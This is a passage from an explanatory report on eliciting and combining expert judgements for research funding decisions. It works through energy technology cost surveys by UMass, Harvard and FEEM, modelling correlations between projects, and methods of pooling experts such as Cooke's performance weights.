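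Another mistake is to pay too much attention to cases in which two things happen together. In a hypothetical record of 100 pairs of past projects, both projects succeeded in 64 pairs, only the first in 16, only the second in 16, and neither in 4. The correlation is zero, because the second project succeeded 80% of the time whether or not the first did, but the 64 double successes look like strong evidence of a relation. Existing beliefs make this mistake worse. Chapman and Chapman (1969) found that clinicians saw correlations between symptoms and personality traits where there were none.

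When asked for the chance that "A and B" succeed, some people hear "A, and then B" and give the chance that B succeeds if A does. For the projects with chances of 20% and 50%, they would answer 75% instead of 15%. When asked for a conditional percentile, people tend to repeat the percentile they were given. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for a man one standard deviation above the average weight is half a standard deviation above the average height, but many people guess close to a full one. An engineer who answers with the 90th percentile for car batteries when given the 90th for grid batteries has unintentionally implied a perfect correlation.

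Werner and colleagues recommend that experts explain how the quantities are related before giving any numbers. The facilitator can then see whether an expert is thinking about causes, resemblance or prediction, and can ask how else the relation might arise. There is less evidence for these remedies than for the mistakes, because researchers have done little to test how the wording of questions affects judgements of dependence.

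### Modelling shared causes

Analysts can avoid many correlation questions by asking why the projects would succeed or fail together. Suppose that two projects both rely on one assumption, for example that a new material stays stable for ten years. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the other, and if it is false, both fail. Each project then has an overall success probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that both succeed is:

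0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

Multiplying the overall probabilities would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, half the correct joint probability of 0.08. The correlation is (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25. The chance of at least one success is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.32, compared with 0.36 under independence. If the second project instead worked only when the assumption was false, the two could never both succeed, but the chance of at least one success would rise to 0.40.

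The difference grows with more projects, even though every project in this table has the same 20% chance of success:

| Number of projects | All rely on the same assumption | All independent | Half rely on the assumption, half on its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| 4 | 44% | 59% | 64% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 92% |

No number of projects that rely on the same assumption can raise the chance of a success above 50%. A funder who sees this might pay for an early test of the material, or look for a project that would work without it. (Research agendas in AI alignment could share an assumption in the same way.)

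A correlation matrix would not show this ceiling. Ten projects could have the same 20% chances and the same correlations of 0.25 if their shared chance of success followed a beta distribution, a standard continuous distribution for uncertain probabilities, instead of being either 40% or zero. The chance of at least one success would then be 64%.

The shared-cause model also needs fewer estimates. Twenty-five projects with one common assumption need at most 51: the chance that the assumption is true, plus each project's chance of success if it is true and if it is false. A correlation model needs 325. Correlations calculated from shared causes are also always consistent with each other, so the matrix never needs repair. But a bad estimate of the assumption's chance of being true affects every project. If that chance is 30% rather than 50%, the ceiling falls from 50% to 30%. The model also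 leaves out any shared cause that the experts did not think of.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of shared problems that can threaten a project. Five problems can occur in 32 combinations, each with its own chance of failure. Noisy-OR simplifies this by requiring only the chance that each problem would cause the project to fail by itself. If one problem has a 60% chance of doing so and another has a 50% chance, and they act independently, the chance of failure when both occur is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. A "leaky" version adds a background chance of failure from unlisted causes. If that is 30%, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 86%.

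Zagorecki and Druzdzel tested these questions with an invented problem, in which participants used a simulation to explore what made an unknown rock defy gravity. Werner and colleagues report that the leaky questions gave the most accurate results and ordinary conditional probabilities the least accurate. The experiment had only three causes, and participants could run the simulation themselves, so the result may not apply to experts judging research that nobody has tried.

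Actuaries have used shared causes to estimate how likely two losses are to be extreme together. In a method by Arbenz and Canestraro, experts list the events that could make one loss very large and estimate the probability that each would be the reason. They then estimate the probability that each event would also make the other loss very large. For batteries, an engineer might say that if grid batteries became very cheap, the cause would be a new electrode with probability 60% and cheap lithium with probability 40%. If the electrode would also make car batteries very cheap with probability 50%, and cheap lithium would do so with probability 20%, then the probability that car batteries become very cheap, given that grid batteries do, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%. The actuaries found this method easy to use.

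Analysts can also infer the average correlation from an expert's range for the total number of successes. Suppose ten projects each have a 20% chance of success. The number of successes has a standard deviation of about 1.3 if the projects are independent and 2.3 if every pair has a correlation of 0.25. If the expert's range implies a standard deviation of 2.3, the average correlation must be about 0.25. But many sets of correlations have that average, so the analyst needs a further rule to choose one.

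### The Harvard correlation matrix

The Harvard energy surveys show how hard it is to ask even motivated experts about dependence. The vehicles survey used a variant of the conditional question. After giving their percentiles for each technology at each level of funding, the experts had to assume a particular cost for one technology in 2030 and then re-estimate the range for another. A shift from the original range would show how closely the expert thought the two technologies were related.

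Chan and Diaz Anadon left such questions out of the other surveys to limit the experts' workload. The experts would have had to give new estimates of three percentiles for each of the 300 pairs of technologies. That would have been 900 more figures at a single level of funding, three times as many as they had already supplied.

The research team instead drew up the matrix through a Delphi process among its own members. The matrix allowed for spillovers, such as advances in grid batteries that also improve car batteries, but set many other correlations to zero. The model also needed a correlation between each technology's cost in 2010, which was uncertain, and its cost in 2030. Most of these correlations were between 0.7 and 0.9, reflecting the view that a technology with high costs in 2010 was unlikely to have low costs in 2030.

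The team had considerable technical expertise, and it published the matrix so that others could challenge it. Longer surveys would not have solved the whole problem, because the 25 technologies belonged to six areas with separate surveys, and roughly 250 of the 300 pairs link technologies from different areas. A nuclear engineer may know little about biofuels, so someone still has to judge whether progress in one is correlated with progress in the other.

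But setting a correlation to zero is also a judgement, and it can matter even when the true correlation is small. For the 25 identical projects in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.05 between every pair raises the standard deviation from 2 successes to 3. If the team had set many such correlations to zero, its model would have understated the portfolio's risk.

Newer methods are designed to make the questions easier. In *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, Werner (2018) developed one in which experts map out scenarios that could link two quantities before they give any probabilities, and used it with experts on risks to British universities. In another method, experts give probabilities for large regions of the joint distribution, then for smaller regions within them, with limits on each new answer so that it can't contradict earlier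 ones. Werner applied this method to terrorism risk in different geographic areas, for insurers.

To inform spending on new drugs, he and his colleagues also asked experts how future rates of resistance to different antibiotics depend on one another. The payoff from a new antibiotic depends partly on whether the existing ones still work. If resistance to two of them tends to rise together, doctors are more likely to lose both at once, and a third drug that still works would then be worth much more.

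## Energy technology studies and how far their experts disagreed

From about 2009 to 2011, research teams at UMass, Harvard and FEEM asked experts how government research spending would affect the future costs of energy technologies. The teams worked separately and had different funders. All three covered solar power, nuclear power, biofuels and bioelectricity (electricity made from plant matter), and the two American teams also covered carbon capture. Members of the teams later combined the results. Anadon and colleagues compared the estimated effects of extra research money, and Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) explained in *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* how they put the surveys on a common basis. Because the surveys overlapped, a funder can see how much the answers depended on the research team and the experts it surveyed.

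### The three programmes

The published lists of participants give these panel sizes:

| Technology | UMass | Harvard | FEEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 3, in person | 10, online | 16, in person |
| Carbon capture | 4, in person and by mail | 13, by mail and in person | Not covered |
| Nuclear | 4, in person and by mail | 30, online, then a workshop | 30, by mail, then a workshop |
| Biofuels | 7, in person and by mail | 12, by mail | 15, in person |
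| Bioelectricity | 4, in person, by mail and by phone | The same 12 | 16, in person |

The teams completed 165 surveys, but the combined results come from about 114 people, because some experts took part more than once and some answers were incomplete. Over 60% of UMass's experts came from universities, because the team was interested in radical breakthroughs by 2050. Harvard drew 40% of its experts from government and 35% from industry. Over half of FEEM's experts worked for governments or non-governmental organisations, and most were European.

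The American panels also shared members, so the UMass and Harvard results are not fully independent evidence. Three of the four UMass nuclear experts are also on Harvard's nuclear list, and three of the seven UMass biofuels experts are on Harvard's bioenergy list.

All three teams warned their experts about overconfidence. UMass interviewers asked experts for evidence against their own answers. Harvard's mail and online surveys took two to five hours and included a tutorial with visual aids. Its experts could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. FEEM's sessions lasted more than three and a half hours on average, and the interviewers asked for the same quantity in several ways so that experts could resolve any conflicts between their answers.

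The teams set their research budgets differently. UMass worked out with some of its experts how many laboratories could reasonably do research on each technology, and left out the cost of demonstration plants. Harvard asked its experts what the US government should spend and used the average as its middle budget. Its low budget was half the middle one, and its high budget was ten times the middle one. For solar, the three budgets were $205 million, $409 million and $4.1 billion a year. FEEM generally used current European spending, one and a half times that amount, and twice that amount. Its solar budgets were $171 million, $257 million and $342 million.

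### Putting the answers on a common basis

The analysts first chose one measure of cost for each technology. For solar they used the levelised cost, which is the total cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. For nuclear they used the construction cost per kilowatt, and for carbon capture the extra cost of building a coal plant with it. For biofuels and bioelectricity they counted every cost except that of the biomass.

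FEEM's solar experts had estimated the levelised cost directly, but Harvard's had estimated the cost and efficiency of panels, inverters and other parts, from which the analysts calculated the levelised cost. For nuclear power, Harvard and FEEM had asked about three types of reactor. The analysts assumed that the market would choose the cheapest, and simulated the costs with a rank correlation of 0.8 between the types. A lower correlation would have reduced the estimated cost of the cheapest reactor, because at least one type would have been more likely to have a low cost.

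To convert UMass's costs for 2050 into costs for 2030, the analysts assumed a steady yearly rate of decline, m:

cost in 2030 = cost in 2050 × e^(20m)

The annual rate m was set at about 3% for solar but only 0.2% for nuclear, so moving a nuclear cost back twenty years raises it by only about 4%. An error in m would change the estimated costs but not the percentage saved by extra research, because the same factor multiplies the cost at both research budgets.

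Costs added to the panels do not cancel out in this way, so two experts who agreed completely about panels could appear to disagree about the effect of research. Baker and colleagues give an example in which solar panels cost $0.75 per watt. The rest of the system costs $0.73 per watt under UMass's assumption and $1.67 under the average from Harvard's experts, which gives levelised costs of 17 and 28 cents per kilowatt-hour. If research halved the price of the panels, the total cost per watt would fall by 25% under UMass's assumption and by 15% under the Harvard average.

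No conversion could make the budgets match. Harvard's lowest budget for carbon capture was more than ten times UMass's highest. The analysts compared "low", "middle" and "high" budgets instead of dollar amounts, partly because they doubted that the experts had responded to the exact sums. An expert might expect the same improvement from doubling a $20 million budget as from doubling a $200 million one. The analysts also could not separate the effect of government research from the effects of private research, foreign research and subsidies, about which the experts may have made different assumptions.

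### What extra research money would achieve

Anadon and colleagues defined the return on a budget increase as the percentage by which it lowers the cost:

return = (cost at the lower budget − cost at the higher budget) / cost at the lower budget

The median cost reduction from moving from the low to the middle budget was about 20% for most technologies and about 40% for carbon capture. These percentages apply to different kinds of cost, so they don't show that carbon capture is the best investment. If a coal plant costs $3,000 per kilowatt and capture adds $1,000, a 40% reduction in the added cost lowers the total from $4,000 to $3,600, or by 10%. A 20% reduction in the levelised cost of solar power lowers the whole cost of the electricity by 20%.

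Comparing the teams avoids this problem, since they were all converted to the same measures. This table ranks the technologies by each team's highest median return on either budget increase:

| Rank | UMass | Harvard | FEEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear | Carbon capture | Solar |
| 2 | Carbon capture | Bioelectricity | Biofuels |
| 3 | Bioelectricity | Solar | Nuclear |
| 4 | Biofuels | Biofuels | Bioelectricity |
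| 5 | Solar | Nuclear | |

Carbon capture ranked first or second for two teams, and each of the other four technologies did so for one. Nuclear power ranked first for UMass and last for Harvard, although most of UMass's nuclear experts also answered Harvard's survey. The budgets may explain part of the difference, since UMass's first increase raised nuclear spending twelvefold, from $40 million to $480 million a year, while Harvard's only doubled it.

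Solar's last place at UMass is weak evidence because it rests on three academics' answers about only two budgets. Solar therefore had one chance to show a high return, while the other technologies had two. The three academics also had a large influence on the combined results because the analysts gave each team's survey equal weight. Each UMass solar expert counted for about 11% of the total, compared with about 2% for each FEEM solar expert.

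Biofuels did better in FEEM's results than in those of the American teams. Anadon and colleagues suggest this was because the US government and the oil company BP were already investing heavily in biofuels, so American experts expected less from additional funding.

Experts also expected diminishing returns. Baker and colleagues compared the two budget increases in 24 cases, and in 13 the second increase produced a clearly smaller percentage improvement than the first. In almost all the others, the second increase was so much larger that it still produced less per dollar. The combined results for solar show a reduction of about 20% at each step, but at Harvard's budgets the second step would cost 18 times as much as the first.

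Two explanations for this pattern have different implications for a funder. Researchers may run out of good ideas, in which case a technology that has already received a lot of money has less left to offer. Or they may only be able to use so much money at once, in which case the funder could get more from the same sum by spending it over a longer period. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations because they raised the yearly budget without extending the programme. The experts may also have assumed diminishing returns simply because the idea is familiar.

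Calculating returns also required an assumption about dependence, because each expert gave separate ranges for each budget without saying how a good outcome at one budget was related to a good outcome at another. Anadon and colleagues assumed that outcomes were perfectly correlated across budgets, so that a future with an unusually low cost at the low budget would also have an unusually low cost at the middle one. This would be right if the larger budget paid for the same projects plus others that succeed or fail with them, but they admit that this is unlikely.

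Suppose that extra money lowers the battery engineer's whole range by 20%, moving the median from $120 to $96. If the costs with and without the extra money are perfectly correlated, every simulated future shows a 20% saving. If the analyst instead draws the two costs independently from lognormal curves with the spread fitted earlier, the median saving is still 20%, but the extra money appears to make batteries more expensive in a third of the futures. Anadon and colleagues repeated their analysis with independent outcomes and report that their main conclusions held, but their comparison of risks depends more on the assumption. In that comparison, the least risky investments were the second budget increase for solar and the first increases for nuclear and carbon capture, although nuclear's advantage did not appear in the Harvard or FEEM results taken alone.

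### How much of the uncertainty was disagreement

When an analyst averages several experts' distributions, the variance of the result has two parts:

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is an expert's weight, σᵢ is the standard deviation of her distribution, μᵢ is its mean, and μ is the mean of the combined distribution. The first part is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement about the mean. Anadon and colleagues calculated the share due to disagreement for Harvard and FEEM:

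| Technology | FEEM: low, middle, high budget | Harvard: low, middle, high budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 60%, 40%, 17% | 72%, 81%, 81% |
| Carbon capture | Not covered | 50%, 74%, 77% |
| Nuclear | 69%, 70%, 72% | 64%, 66%, 69% |
| Biofuels | 65%, 66%, 63% | 62%, 61%, 68% |
| Bioelectricity | 54%, 49%, 46% | 73%, 51%, 36% |

Disagreement accounts for more than half of the variance in 21 of the 27 cases. But a high share can mean either that the experts' means are far apart or that their ranges are too narrow. Suppose two engineers expect batteries to cost $100 and $160, each with a standard deviation of $20. Their own uncertainty contributes 20² = 400 to the variance and their disagreement contributes 30² = 900, or 69% of the total. If both were overconfident and should have given a standard deviation of $40, the share would fall to 36% with the same means.

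Overconfidence probably explains some of the high shares, since many of the experts' ranges barely overlapped. When two ranges don't overlap at all, at least one must exclude the true cost.

A low share doesn't prove that experts really agree either. FEEM's solar experts look close to a consensus at the high budget, with a share of 17%, while Harvard's were far apart. Baker and colleagues point out that FEEM asked for the levelised cost, for which published estimates were readily available, and that its experts may have stayed close to those estimates. Harvard's experts judged separate components, for which fewer published estimates existed.

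Differences between teams added much less to the variance than differences between individuals, except in nuclear power. The teams' medians differed, but each team's combined range usually included most of what the others expected. A funder who read one survey would therefore have got a reasonable idea of the range of possible costs, but an unreliable ranking of the technologies. Verdolini and colleagues found that changing the research budget shifted the median costs by much less than the width of the experts' ranges.

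### Effects of background and survey format

The most thorough attempt to explain these differences is by Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*. They assembled 19 elicitations with 215 experts, including those of the three teams, and had complete enough data to analyse 16 of them. They measured the width of each range as:

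width = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / median

The battery engineer's answers of $80, $120 and $200 give a width of 1, a little above the average of 0.87 in the energy data. A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, gave these differences:

| Comparison | Difference in width |
|---|---|
| In person rather than by mail or online | 33% wider |
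| Academic rather than industry expert | 12% wider |
| Government rather than industry expert | 7% wider, not statistically significant |
| European rather than American expert | 12% narrower |
| High rather than low research budget | No detectable difference |

The format had the largest effect. Ranges given in person were 37% wider for solar and 58% wider for nuclear, though the difference for bioelectricity was small and could be due to chance. The difference between Europeans and Americans came mostly from biofuels.

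Experts interviewed in person gave lower 10th percentiles for the costs of solar, nuclear and biofuels than experts surveyed online, while their 90th percentiles showed no consistent pattern. Interviews would therefore give a funder higher odds of a breakthrough than an online survey would. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a good interviewer may get experts to think harder about extremes. But experts were not assigned to the formats at random, so those who agreed to an interview may already have been more open to unusual outcomes. Other differences between the teams' methods may also have contributed.

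The effects on medians varied by technology. Experts interviewed in person gave lower medians for solar and biofuels, but their medians for the other three technologies did not differ significantly. Europeans gave higher medians than Americans for bioelectricity. Academics gave lower nuclear medians than industry experts, but only when the researchers excluded the small UMass panel. Earlier analyses by the same group found industry experts more optimistic than academics about solar and more pessimistic about nuclear, so a funder can't use the same adjustment for an expert's employer across all technologies.

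The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret. The regression used logarithms of cost, so a coefficient of −0.09 for in-person solar surveys should mean a median about 9% lower. The coefficient of −0.015 for biofuels should mean a median 1.5% lower, and the coefficient of 0.067 for Europeans on bioelectricity a median 7% higher. On this reading, which Verdolini and colleagues use to report the results, a high research budget lowers the median by only 4% for solar, 2% for bioelectricity and 1% for nuclear and biofuels. Yet the joint analysis, which used many of the same surveys, found reductions of about 20% for a single budget increase.

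One possible explanation is that the researchers added 1 to each cost before taking the logarithm, since their data appear to include costs of zero, which have no logarithm. Costs were in dollars per kilowatt-hour, so a coefficient of −0.04 would then mean a fall of roughly 4 to 5 cents from a starting cost of 17 cents, or about a quarter. That would fit the joint analysis much better. Until someone checks this, the directions of the effects on medians are safer to use than the percentages.

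The date of a survey might also matter, since experts questioned later knew more about recent prices. Nemet and colleagues could not reliably measure the effect of the date because the surveys were only a few years apart and their dates often coincided with other differences. Later solar surveys had slightly lower medians, but this could easily be due to chance.

### Whether disagreement has narrowed

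Researchers have continued to elicit judgments from energy experts, sometimes about different technologies. Two studies by Whiston and colleagues, one of stationary fuel cells (2021) and one of fuel-cell vehicles (2022), cite *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, an earlier version of Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues' 2018 review. Neither study can show whether experts on the original five technologies now agree more than they did.

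To find out whether experts now disagree less, an analyst would have to repeat the old questions with similar panels and compare the distance between the experts' means, not just the share of the variance that comes from disagreement. That share would fall if experts learned to give wider ranges, even if their means stayed as far apart. Solar experts probably agree more about current prices than they did in 2010, when prices were changing fast, but they could still disagree as much as before about what another $100 million of research would achieve.

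### From disagreement to diversification

Anadon and colleagues concluded from the lack of agreement that it was "too early to pick winners" and that the government should spread its money widely. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) say in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* that when nobody can put reliable numbers on the uncertainty, it is often appropriate to diversify across all the options until more information arrives.

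Disagreement among experts does not by itself justify splitting money between technologies. Suppose a funder has $100 million. One expert thinks spending it all on solar would produce benefits of $300 million and spending it all on nuclear would produce $100 million. Another expert estimates $100 million for solar and $200 million for nuclear. If the funder trusts them equally, the averages are $200 million for solar and $150 million for nuclear. If benefits rise in proportion to spending and she cares only about the average, she should put everything into solar.

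If returns diminish, she should divide the money. For example, if benefits rise with the square root of spending, the best split is $64 million for solar and $36 million for nuclear. The split would be the same if both experts had agreed on $200 million for solar and $150 million for nuclear, so the diminishing returns in the energy surveys are a better reason to diversify than the experts' disagreement.

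Disagreement becomes relevant when the funder wants to avoid a total failure. For example, two projects might each have a 60% chance of success according to one expert and no chance according to another. If the funder thinks either expert is equally likely to be right, each project has a 30% chance. Assuming the projects are otherwise independent, funding both gives a 42% chance of at least one success if the same expert is the optimist about both, and a 60% chance if each expert is the optimist about a different project. Diversifying therefore helps more when experts disagree about which project is promising than when they disagree about the whole field. The energy surveys provide little evidence about which kind of disagreement their experts had, because they mostly used separate panels for separate technologies.

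The case for spreading money across projects is weaker when each project needs a minimum amount. If a useful nuclear experiment costs $80 million, a $36 million share may achieve nothing. It is easier to spread money across small early projects than across demonstration plants.

Sometimes a funder should find out which expert is right before spending most of the money. In the example with benefits proportional to spending, solar is worth $200 million on average. If a test could show which expert was right, the funder would choose solar half the time, gaining $300 million, and nuclear the other half, gaining $200 million. The average would be $250 million, so the test would be worth up to $50 million. But if the second expert had valued solar at $210 million and nuclear at $200 million, the funder would choose solar whoever was right, so the test would be worth nothing to her even though the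 experts still disagreed about the numbers.

By supporting several projects, a funder can learn which ones do well and move money to them. This works only if the results arrive early enough and she can stop funding the ones that do badly. Nemet and colleagues doubt that research spending reduces uncertainty much, because experts' ranges were no narrower at high budgets than at low ones. That evidence is weak, though, because the ranges describe what experts knew before the research began. For example, an engineer may have no idea whether a pilot plant will work but be certain that building it would settle the question.

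Other disagreements may come from differences between the surveys rather than different views of the technology. UMass's experts thought that moving from the low to the high budget would reduce the median extra cost of carbon capture by about $800 per kilowatt, while Harvard's expected a reduction of about $200. But the panels judged different years, and Harvard's high budget was about 200 times UMass's. Asking both panels about the same budgets and dates would cost far less than a research programme, and would show how much of the difference came from the experts' views of carbon capture.

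## Combining experts who disagree

Suppose a project would cost $20 million and be worth $100 million if it succeeded. One engineer gives it a 5% chance of success, which implies an expected loss of $15 million, and another gives it 60%, which implies an expected gain of $40 million. Clemen and Winkler (1999) explain that analysts consult several experts to obtain as much information as possible. But a portfolio model takes one success probability per project, and the way the analyst combines the two answers can decide whether the project gets any money:

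| Method | Success probability | Expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with equal weights | 32.5% | 12.5 |
| Averaging percentiles | 24% | 4 |
| Averaging log-odds | 22% | 2 |
| Performance weights | 17% | −3 |
| One representative expert | 5% or 60% | −15 or 40 |
| No combination | 5% and 60% | −15 and 40 |

The figures for percentiles and performance weights depend on further assumptions, given below.

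### Averaging probabilities, percentiles or odds

The linear pool with equal weights is the average of the two probabilities. It is what the funder would believe if she thought one of the engineers was right but had no idea which.

Percentiles can be averaged when experts are estimating a quantity such as a cost. Suppose success means a cost below $80, and each engineer's beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20. To match their success probabilities, the pessimist's median must be $113 and the optimist's $75. Averaging the two curves percentile by percentile gives a curve with a median of $94, the same standard deviation, and a 24% chance of a cost below $80. The linear pool has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about $28 because it also includes the engineers' disagreement about the median.

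Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. However, if the two engineers' errors were independent and their ranges were well calibrated, the average of their medians would have a standard deviation of only $14, so even the averaged percentiles would be too wide. But experts tend to share errors and give ranges that are too narrow, so the linear pool's extra width is usually helpful.

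The third method averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With two engineers, this is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Their odds are 0.053 and 1.5, so the combined odds are 0.28, or a probability of 22%.

Averaging log-odds gives much more influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If the pessimist had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear pool would have fallen only to 30%, but the log-odds average to 4%. An expert who says 0% vetoes the project. That is reasonable if she has found a fatal flaw, but not if she was careless with small numbers.

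The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result has an 80% chance of appearing if the project will succeed and a 20% chance if it will fail. The result raises the engineers' probabilities to 17% and 86%. Averaging their log-odds now gives 53%, the same figure the analyst gets by updating the earlier average of 22%. With the linear pool, the order of averaging and updating matters, because averaging the new probabilities gives 52%, while updating the earlier average of 32.5% gives 66%.

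The discrepancy arises because the result is also evidence about the engineers. The optimist gave the result a 56% chance and the pessimist 23%. If the analyst shifts the engineers' weights in that proportion, from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the linear pool gives 66% either way. An analyst who uses a linear pool should therefore revise the weights as results come in.

### Cooke's performance weights

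The classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Cooke (2007) says such methods aim to treat expert judgements as scientific data, under transparent rules. The calculation has three steps.

The first is a calibration score. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how often the true value fell in each interval and calculates:

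2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i, and pᵢ is the expert's probability for it. (An empty interval adds nothing.) The statistic is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move away from the expert's probabilities. The score is the chance that a well calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. These are the results for four experts with ten seed questions each:

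| True values in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, warns that ten questions can identify only large differences, since a well calibrated expert would expect just half a true value in each outer interval. He also does not score experts by adding up a penalty for each forecast, because an expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses would get the same total for 50 heads as for 100, even though 100 heads would be strong evidence against her.

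The second step is an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it a little at both ends. The score for one question is:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the full range that interval i covers. Suppose the full range runs from $20 to $320. An expert whose three percentiles are $70, $120 and $220 scores 0.43, while one who gives $95, $120 and $170, a range half as wide, scores 1.01. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions.

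In the third step, the analyst multiplies each expert's two scores. Any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the others get weights proportional to this product. The analyst can fix the cut-off in advance or choose the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

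Suppose the engineer who said 5% has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.43, while the engineer who said 60% has scores of 0.10 and 1.01. Multiplying each engineer's two scores gives about 0.36 and 0.10, so their weights are 78% and 22%, and the pooled probability is 17%. If their scores were swapped, it would be 48%. A calibration cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would exclude the engineer who said 60%, and the pooled probability would be 5%.

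### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke and colleagues assembled 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. They first compared single best estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools were both close to 200, because a few very high answers affect the median of a pool less than they affect an average.

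Across the studies, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction, compared with 32% for equal weights. Performance weights cut the error of the equally weighted pool by only about 12%, or about 18% using the figures in a draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full distributions and pooling those, which requires no seed questions. This comparison also appears to have used the same questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights.

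A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. The researchers used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits, each leaving two questions for the test. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in five million.

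But performance weights had the better combined score because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so Cooke and colleagues conclude that the narrower ranges reduced accuracy only slightly. A critic could object that the weights are built from the same combined score used to judge them, and that two test questions are too few to reveal moderate overconfidence. A funder who mainly fears being surprised could reasonably keep equal weights.

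Researchers also dispute whether good performance lasts. Earlier held-out tests gave uneven results, and Wilson, who analysed the older studies, was concerned that an expert who does well on some questions may not do well on others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If high scores were only luck, the best expert in a shuffled panel should score about as well as the best expert in the real one. The odds against chance producing the difference between the real and shuffled panels were at least a million to one. This is strong evidence about the panels taken together, but weaker evidence about any particular panel. The 2019 draft estimated that someone who rejected luck as the explanation in all 49 studies would be wrong in about ten.

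The shuffling test also compares seed questions only with other seed questions, so it can't resolve Grigore and colleagues' doubt about whether skill on seed questions carries over to the real ones.

The gain from performance weights was larger in panels where the method gave all its weight to one expert. Its combined score in those panels was typically 2.0 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times elsewhere. This is also the best evidence for relying on a single representative expert, provided she is chosen by her performance on seed questions and not by reputation, which the reef study found to be a poor guide. Using a single expert also has an advantage for a portfolio, since her answers for all the projects come from one consistent set of beliefs.

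### The correlation that disagreement creates

Suppose one expert gives each of two projects an 80% chance of success and another gives each of them 20%. Both experts consider the projects independent. The first expert's chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the funder trusts them equally, the chance that both succeed is:

0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34

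An analyst who instead averages the experts' probabilities for each project gets 50% for each, and multiplying these gives a 0.25 probability that both succeed. Averaging the experts' joint probabilities gives 0.34. The difference of 0.09 is the covariance between the projects' successes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, although both experts said the correlation was zero.

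The correlation comes from the funder's uncertainty about which expert to believe. If the first project succeeds, she should raise her trust in the optimist from 50% to 80%. The chance that the second project succeeds then rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, even if the two technologies have nothing in common.

With more projects, pooling one at a time becomes seriously misleading. Suppose the same experts give the same answers for ten projects:

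| | Pooled project by project | Whole distributions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.1% | 5.4% |

To keep the correlation in a simulation, the analyst picks an expert at random in each run and draws the outcomes of all the projects from that expert's beliefs. Drawing a new expert for each project loses the correlation. Averaging log-odds also loses it, even when the analyst averages them for the four joint outcomes of the two projects, because each outcome then has a 25% chance. If one expert had instead given the first project 80% and the second 20%, and the other expert had given the reverse, the correlation would be −0.36.

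The calculation requires the same experts to judge all the projects. When separate panels judge them, as in most of the energy surveys, the analyst has to assume how the panels are related, for example that they are independent.

### Keith's case against combining

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that combining them is seldom appropriate in policy analysis. His main objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. If nine engineers on a panel say 5% and one says 60%, the equally weighted average is 10.5%. Adding eight people from the optimist's school of thought who also say 60% would raise the average to 32.5%, even if they brought no new evidence.

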